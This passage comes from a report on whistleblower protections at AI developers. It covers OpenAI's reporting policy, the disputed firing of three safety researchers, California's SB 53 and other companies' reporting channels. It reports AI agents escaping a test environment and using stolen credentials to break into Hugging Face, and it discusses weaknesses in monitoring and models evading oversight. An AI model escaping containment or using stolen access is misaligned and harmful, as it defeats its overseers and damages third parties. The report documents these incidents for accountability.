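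A month before the *Vox* story, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said that he gave board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company told him it had dismissed him rather than warned him because of the memo. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

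In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments on criticism, anonymous reporting, openness and public disclosure.

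Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. In August 2024 a US senator asked Altman for records of any changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

### What the Raising Concerns Policy covers

The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, October 2024) committed the company to investigating reports of misconduct, but referred concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought a launch date was dangerous could therefore have her concern sent to the people who had chosen the date.

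The current version, dated 12 January 2026, is much more detailed (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It protects people who raise concerns in good faith, help someone else to do so, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. Good faith means a reasonable belief, so an employee can be wrong and still be protected. Retaliation includes subtle acts such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could use that exclusion to defend a poor appraisal, which the EU Code of Practice lists as an example of retaliation.

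OpenAI handles a report differently depending on how it classifies it. If the engineer in the earlier example, who learns that cyberattack tests lasted four days instead of four weeks, worked at OpenAI, the company would probably treat her report as an "AI Safety Concern". OpenAI encourages staff to discuss such concerns in the normal course of work first, but she can go to the compliance team at any time, directly or through an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The compliance team consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or pass her concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

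OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Its purpose is to check whether the right decision-makers have enough information, so it could work as intended and still leave the four-day test in place. The list of AI safety concerns includes even breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises to document every report of a breach of its policy and to tell its board about these reports at least quarterly, but OpenAI makes no similar promise.

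If the engineer instead reports that a manager deliberately broke a safety rule, she is alleging misconduct, and the procedure is stricter. OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team such as compliance, employee relations or security, which gathers documents and interviews people. She should normally receive an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, someone may also contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered for reporting. The choice of procedure depends on whether somebody broke a rule on purpose, but she may know only that the tests were short.

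She can also report to a regulator, the police, Congress or California's attorney general without telling OpenAI. In a note on the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still prohibits revealing trade secrets except where the law protects the disclosure, citing the importance of its technology to national security.

The policy meets some of what the authors of the 2024 letter wanted:

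| What the letter asked of AI companies | What OpenAI's 2026 policy provides |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for it | A general ban on retaliation, without any mention of equity or exit agreements |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous hotline to the compliance team, which may pass a concern to a board committee |
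| Freedom for current and former staff to raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets | Freedom to report to public authorities, but no general right to go to the press or to safety organisations |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks once other routes have failed | A note for EU staff that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances |

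OpenAI's policy has become less explicit about protecting the anonymity of staff who use the hotline. In 2024 the company banned staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that ban from its general terms and instead assures staff that the company cannot see the technical data that would identify them. This may protect them better against the people who run the hotline, but it doesn't stop a manager from working out who wrote a report by reading it.

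### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in the same month it revised the policy. She had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

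The order of events cannot settle this, because an executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague, and an employer can use a real complaint as an excuse to retaliate. An outside investigator would want to know whether the complaint came before her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had raised no objections. A ban on retaliation helps her only if someone can establish the company's actual reason.

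### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtain information for a task. Later that month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the signatories called this "pacing", a word coined by Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

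Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described this exchange in a letter to Altman on 29 October, citing *The New York Times*. They added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to their earlier questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

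The warnings were about an important problem. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Engineers can more easily build a monitor for a failure they already know about, so the replay doesn't prove that better monitoring would have caught the agents in July. But OpenAI's own policy lists "weaknesses" in monitoring among its examples of AI safety concerns. If the lawmakers described the exchange accurately, executives heard the staff's warnings, but the company didn't fix the problem in time. Boeing had responded to its employees' reports about part removals in much the same way.

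OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another outside organisation that studies AI safety, examine internal records of the break-in. Their report appeared in late August and helped reveal the scale of the attack. OpenAI then cited their work in its reply to Congress, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access.

### What the three researchers say

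OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. A week later they published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership. They denied leaking information and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and keep letting its researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. Each also gave a separate account on X.

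Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

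Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was coordinating with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals "pretextual".

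Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department had not done so. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI, she has also said that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

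### What OpenAI says

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

In a 7 October memo to staff, which OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and said the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Two days later, OpenAI publicly accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling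 went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The press has supplied more detail than the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) retells an account in *The Wall Street Journal*. In early September, an article in *The Information* described a technique in OpenAI's new Astra model that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. While looking for the source, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and suspected them of passing him details of model designs. The three deny that they were the source for the article.

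OpenAI had reasons to take leaks seriously. Only weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi engineer at the company was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A rival could also benefit from learning the design of an unreleased model, whatever the motives of the person who described it.

OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Forlini, but Korbak says he was told in person that this was the reason. Both accounts could be true if the company objected to how he communicated rather than to the communication itself. Redwood was also one of the organisations OpenAI had invited in, so some contact with its staff was part of Korbak's job. Outsiders cannot tell whether the messages went beyond what his job required without knowing what they contained.

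### Whether the researchers could have known the line

Some of the relevant rules were in writing before the dismissals. OpenAI's January policy lists using unapproved communication channels, improperly accessing systems, mishandling restricted data and disclosing information to third parties without authorisation as misconduct. A researcher who sent model designs to an outsider in disappearing messages should have known that this broke the rules. The rules are much less clear for someone whose job is to brief an evaluator, because he needs to know what OpenAI has authorised him to share. The three say they never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". OpenAI refers to "clear policies", but by 9 October it had not made its specific reasons public.

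The policy distinguishes error from violation in some places but not others. On AI safety, it lists only breaches of the law and "intentional violations" of company rules as misconduct. Its entries on data, system access and confidential information don't mention intent, so an engineer who accidentally sends a restricted file to the wrong person may have committed misconduct. Accidentally skipping a safety test could also count, despite the narrower AI safety entry, because OpenAI defines misconduct more generally as any conduct that violates its policies. European aviation law distinguishes error from violation for every kind of reported breach.

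Under Reason's decision tree, the verdict would depend on whether the researchers knowingly broke a clear and workable rule and, if not, whether their peers might have done the same. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that, "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). If safety staff routinely used Signal to talk to outside researchers, Marx would probably call it at-risk behaviour, and the company should have coached them and provided an approved channel. If the three knowingly passed on designs and used disappearing messages to hide it, he would support discipline.

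The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either account of the dismissals. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it also deletes messages that could have cleared the dismissed employees.

### Who judged the case

OpenAI's own security team investigated the suspected leaks, and company managers decided the outcome. Most employers handle leaks this way, but two of the accused had investigated an incident that embarrassed the company and had worked with outsiders who reported on it. That gives staff a reason to doubt the verdict, though it doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith. An independent review could have reduced that doubt.

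OpenAI promises in its policy to be fair both to the person who reports misconduct and to those accused of it. The investigator gathers the facts and then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The policy does not give the accused a right to written reasons or to an appeal. AIWI expects a company's published policy to describe an appeal process and to state whether it creates rights that individuals can enforce, but OpenAI's policy does neither.

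According to Korbak, OpenAI put nothing in writing. It could have given each of the researchers a confidential letter naming the rule, the date and the information involved, which would have let them dispute particular facts. It could reasonably refuse to publish these details, since they might reveal the designs it was trying to protect or intrude on the researchers' privacy. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns, and he predicted that it would not.

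OpenAI did not mention an outside review in the statements that news organisations quoted. The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The board committee would be more independent of the managers who made the decision than the compliance team is, but it would still be reviewing its own company.

### The email Wang says she reported

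Of these AI cases, Wang's account comes closest to that of the mechanic who reports a loose oil filter cover. If she opened the message by accident and told the company within minutes, she reported her own mistake, which Marx would class as human error. Under his approach, OpenAI would also examine why she still had access to the inbox after asking for it to be removed.

The Raising Concerns Policy offers her little protection. In it, OpenAI encourages staff to report behaviour even if they are unsure whether it amounts to misconduct, but does not promise leniency to people who report themselves. OpenAI could discipline her for opening the message and truthfully say that it was not punishing her for reporting that she had opened it.

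There may be more to the case than Wang has described. OpenAI says the three broke its rules more than once, so the email could have been a minor item among several. But her colleagues have heard only that she reported a slip and lost her job. A colleague who opens the wrong message now has a reason to close it and say nothing. Silence is risky because email systems often record who opened a message, but the record would not show that the person opened it by accident. If the email did not decide Wang's case, OpenAI could say so to encourage others to report their mistakes.

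### Evidence for and against a chilling effect

The claim that the dismissals frightened other staff comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. In their letter, they wrote that terminations like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The dismissed employees presumably still hear from former colleagues, but they also have a grievance against the company.

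Similar complaints predate this case. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. He, too, had left OpenAI by then, and his complaint was about publishing research, not about reporting a danger to managers.

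Some evidence favors OpenAI. Two employees were willing to tell executives that monitoring was inadequate, and according to Koch, Balesni worked with senior executives and the board on his commitments about AI reasoning. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI engineer wrote on X that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". All of this happened before October, so it shows only that some people spoke freely then. However, Forlini describes a continuing debate inside OpenAI after the dismissals, which suggests that the dismissals had not silenced everyone.

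An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, as would the number of Integrity Line reports before and after October and the share that were anonymous. Even these could miss the most likely effect, which is that researchers decide not to answer evaluators' questions, because a decision like that generates no report. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says it is still committed to outside evaluation, and METR's future access will be one visible test of that commitment.

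The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Dutch controllers filed fewer reports during the Schiphol prosecution, and the drop did not depend on whether the charges were justified. OpenAI's staff also don't know exactly what their colleagues did. If the company had said that the offence was, for example, sending a particular design document to an outsider, they could avoid doing that. Since it has given only a general description, a cautious employee may avoid outside researchers altogether, including those OpenAI has asked her to help.

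### The questions from Congress

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to their letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Democrats asked the company to continue the pause until there was independent oversight.

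The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs, not disclosing wrongdoing. If so, they may not have made a report that a non-retaliation provision would protect. METR and Redwood are also not among the outside authorities listed in OpenAI's policy. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. To help someone in Korbak's position, that promise would have to cover sharing information with outside evaluators, and OpenAI would have to tell staff in advance what they may share.

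## California's SB 53 and the reporting channels of other AI developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who report a safety concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at their own company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the permitted recipients, so it probably would not protect the kind of conversation at issue in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, though several have published little about theirs.

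### Who can report, and what they must believe

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

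A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a danger or a violation. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

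- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The violation must be of SB 53's own safety and transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A voluntary promise therefore becomes legally binding when a large developer includes it in its framework. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

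The engineer in the earlier example learns that tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks lasted four days instead of four weeks. To report a danger, she would need good grounds for thinking that the model might cause catastrophic damage by carrying out an attack on its own. She could report a violation much more easily if the published framework promised four weeks of testing. If four weeks was only an internal plan, she might not be able to report either a danger or a violation.

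Other employees also have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which lets any employee report a suspected breach of the law, now including SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counts this as a major success because staff can now tell the authorities that their employer has misled the public about its safety framework. But an engineer on a product team who sees a danger that breaks no law can't rely on either statute.

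### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, who runs a hotline, or to a federal authority. Inside the company, she can tell either a manager with authority over her or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Her employer may not punish her for any of these reports or use a contract to prevent them. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper, even in an emergency. LawAI adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress, so it is unclear whether she could safely answer questions from the lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI.

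SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an engineer accuses the chief executive of shortening tests, the company does not have to share that report with the chief executive, although the statute doesn't forbid it.

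Monthly updates would have addressed one of the complaints at Boeing, where people who used the formal channels did not consistently learn what had happened to their reports. But the protection for anonymous reporters has a gap. An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports honestly on weak evidence, and the company works out who she is and punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel properly. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify her. Identifying her may not be difficult if only a small safety team can use the channel.

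Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights by displaying a notice at work or sending each of them a written notice every year. An employee who receives a personal notice at least learns that her employer considers her covered.

### What an employee can win

If the engineer loses her job after reporting, she can sue. The burden of proof works much as it does under AIR21. Once she shows that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

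The provisions on temporary orders may matter more to an AI employee, because a lawsuit can easily outlast the development of the model she is worried about. A court must grant appropriate relief once she shows reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke the rules. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether a temporary order is just. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. In a dispute like OpenAI's, the parties would probably argue over whether the alleged mishandling of information was unrelated.

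According to LawAI, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each breach of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a large developer, so damages and a public trial are more likely to deter it.

Like the EU directive, SB 53 has no provision for leniency toward people who report their own mistakes. The engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet could make a protected report if her mistake violated the company's published framework, but many mistakes don't violate any published commitment.

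### No ruling and no official figures yet

The attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. No official figures will be available before then, and no court is known to have decided a retaliation claim under SB 53.

*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, an article from a California law firm, describes the lawsuit of Devin Kim, who joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024. The company dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders, and he sued in June 2026. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed him, so the case can't test the law. A ruling for Kim could still strengthen the position of Californian employees who raise concerns only inside their company.

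The disputes over SB 53's other provisions have moved faster. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

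That lawsuit is about OpenAI's treatment of the public, but it also matters to an employee choosing where to report. LawAI had worried that the attorney general had no clear mandate to act on a danger that broke no law, and that his office would need specialist expertise to judge such a danger. The FAA had a similar problem in 1974, when it received United's warning and didn't know what to do with it. Bonta's office has at least shown that it will pursue a leading developer over safety.

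### The argument over narrow coverage

Critics object that SB 53 leaves out people who may see a danger first. An early version protected "employees and contractors", according to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers only employees, so it does not protect outside evaluators or the contractors AI companies often hire to attack their models and look for weaknesses.

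Employees may not know whether they qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. LawAI suggests that a broad reading of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. It thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

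LawAI also criticises SB 53's threshold for danger. Read literally, the law does not treat a risk of 49 deaths as serious enough to report, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count in California, and a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, whatever its size. An AI researcher may therefore have to estimate how many people an unreleased model could kill, whereas a mechanic can report a loose oil filter cover without estimating how many passengers it might kill.

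SB 53 already requires reasonable cause, which screens out unfounded reports without excluding well-informed contractors. This weakens the argument that narrow coverage produces better reports, though the concern behind it is reasonable. LawAI itself accepts that the people responsible for preventing serious incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, and an office with few AI specialists could spend much of its time on speculative claims.

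AI companies have mainly worried about leaks. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. (Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.) The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. SB 53 already limits recipients by protecting only reports made to officials and certain colleagues. It also exempts the reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing them on. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a state policy study, argues that a designated government hotline makes leaks to competitors less likely.

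With these safeguards, covering contractors would add little risk, since they already have the information. Leaving them out may even encourage leaks, because a contractor who has no protected way to report loses nothing by going to a journalist instead of the attorney general.

Illinois enacted a law similar to California's SB 53 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's law.

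### The federal bill

A bill in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with four colleagues in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of the law or a company's failure to address a substantial danger from AI to national security, public health or public safety (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

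The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has long used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for government employees, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. It gives the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. That employee could not have been sure of protection under existing law, but would have had a much stronger claim under the bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch campaign for such protections, but their comparison with California's threshold follows from the texts of the bill and SB 53.

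Descriptions of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act differ on whether it covers contractors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. According to a summary on congress.wiki, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign away their rights.

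The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a legislative tracker, still listed no committee action in July 2026. Grassley and Coons had offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

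### What other developers tell their staff

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed reporting policies, while most of their competitors have published only parts of theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers using public documents and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the index's findings for five of them.

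| Developer | Channel | Recipient | Anonymity | Scope | Is the policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Several routes in Google's Code of Conduct | Various, with a separate route for reports about senior executives | No evidence of an anonymous channel that allows replies | Breaches of the Code and, according to Google, of AI safety commitments | Only the Code |
| Meta | Integrity line and internal complaints policy, with an AI protocol in development | For the AI protocol, an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Optional under the AI protocol | For the AI protocol, breaches of Meta's safety framework and catastrophic dangers | Only the Code of Conduct and harassment policy |
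| xAI | Internal policy | A designated role | Confidentiality, but no evidence of an anonymous channel that allows replies | Publicly, only reports to government about imminent threats to public safety | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of Ethics | Compliance officer | No evidence | Breaches of the law, the Code or group policies | Only the Code |
| Mistral | Internal policy and channel | Not public | Yes, according to Mistral | "Potential issues or fraud concerns" | No |

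The institute found no published policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. It names Microsoft, which it does not grade, among large companies that are unusually open about internal reporting, partly because they publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

Google's policy bans retaliation against its "extended workforce" as well as its employees, so it promises contractors a protection that SB 53 does not give them. Google told the institute in 2026 that its arrangements had not changed since the previous survey, which was conducted before SB 53 took effect. Google scored 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months to people who report concerns. If Google is a large frontier developer under the law, it must now send monthly updates to covered employees who report concerns.

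Meta's planned protocol would cover AI risks more directly than a general code of conduct does. But Meta says every report will ultimately reach the chief AI officer, which would not reassure an engineer reporting that officer for approving a shortened test. The protocol was still in development months after SB 53 took effect, although Meta's existing integrity line may already meet the law's requirement for an anonymous channel.

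An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The case is about a book, not a report of an AI danger, and SB 53 would not protect her. Even so, an engineer deciding whether to trust Meta's promise may give more weight to the arbitration than to the Code of Conduct.

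xAI's legal duties have probably grown since its survey answers of Future of Life Institute (2025), in which it said it had a policy but had not made it public. In January 2026, LawAI classed xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one. SpaceX bought xAI the following month, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies. SpaceX's revenue almost certainly takes xAI over the $500 million threshold, in which case it must offer covered employees an anonymous channel. The institute found no evidence of one that let investigators reply.

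### How outsiders score the policies

The simplest outside measure is whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) opened a campaign in July 2025 with the announcement *AI Companies*, which calls for a complete public document that states who may report, what they may report, how the company investigates and what protection they receive. At the time, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published one. AIWI argues that publishing would not hurt companies competitively, because these policies contain no trade secrets. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

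The Future of Life Institute sorts companies into similar levels, from no transparency, through published fragments, to a full policy. Its highest level also requires companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how satisfied reporters are. In summer 2025, it placed OpenAI at the full-policy level and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta at the published-fragments level (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A year later, only Anthropic had moved up, and no developer in the index had published such results.

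The institute also scores the quality of each policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It derived most of the items from international standards and the EU whistleblower directive, and added some about AI. The overall score is roughly the average of five groups of items:

| Developer | Channels and coverage | Protection | Investigation | Oversight and quality checks | AI-specific rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
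| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. It also gives credit for survey answers that outsiders can't check. Based on Google's own answers, it gave the company full marks for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media after other routes fail. OpenAI, whose policy is public, received 5.

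The column of zeros is more informative than the ranking. It covers whether a company measures how well its reporting system works, trains its staff to use it and pays an outsider to audit it. Meta earned its 2 for training alone. None of the nine companies earned points for tracking results such as retaliation and reporters' satisfaction, or for monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation. A company can therefore have one of the industry's best-scoring policies without any public evidence that the policy works.

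The institute assesses reporting culture separately, through lawsuits, leaks, departures and the use of confidentiality agreements. This evidence is hard to compare between companies. A former Google DeepMind engineer says the company fired him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. A British judge dismissed a Google sales manager's claim that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a colleague. The institute has no record of any such incident at Mistral or DeepSeek, but there might also be no record if employees were too afraid to speak.

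A panel of seven experts considered this material alongside each company's legal structure and graded governance and accountability as a whole. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The panel graded OpenAI before the dismissals of October 2026.

An anonymous staff survey would be more useful than any of these grades. The institute's standard for good practice includes one in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the evidence it lists for the nine developers contains no such survey. European pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers have answered similar questions, and their answers revealed distrust that was not apparent from their employers' written policies.

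## What the cases share and where aviation and AI developers differ

When only one person knows about a mistake, their company learns of it only if that person speaks up. An engineer who leaves a model test connected to the internet and a mechanic who leaves an oil filter cover loose are both in this position, but very different rules apply to them.

### An engineer's open connection

Suppose the engineer is preparing an overnight test of how well a new model can find and exploit security flaws. She copies the network settings from an older test, and they leave the test machine online. In the morning she notices, closes the connection, checks the logs and finds that the model never used it. Her employer has good reason to want to know about the mistake. Other teams may have copied the same settings, and MPR News reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments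 in the summer of 2026 and accessed real computer systems.

If she works on AI safety in California, SB 53 lets her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her or a colleague who can investigate. According to the text on FindLaw, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" or break the state's rules. A connection that has since been closed hardly poses a danger on the catastrophic scale defined in *Labor Code section 1107* on Public.Law. Her slip may still be a violation she can report if the company's published safety framework promises isolated tests, but otherwise the law may not protect her report.

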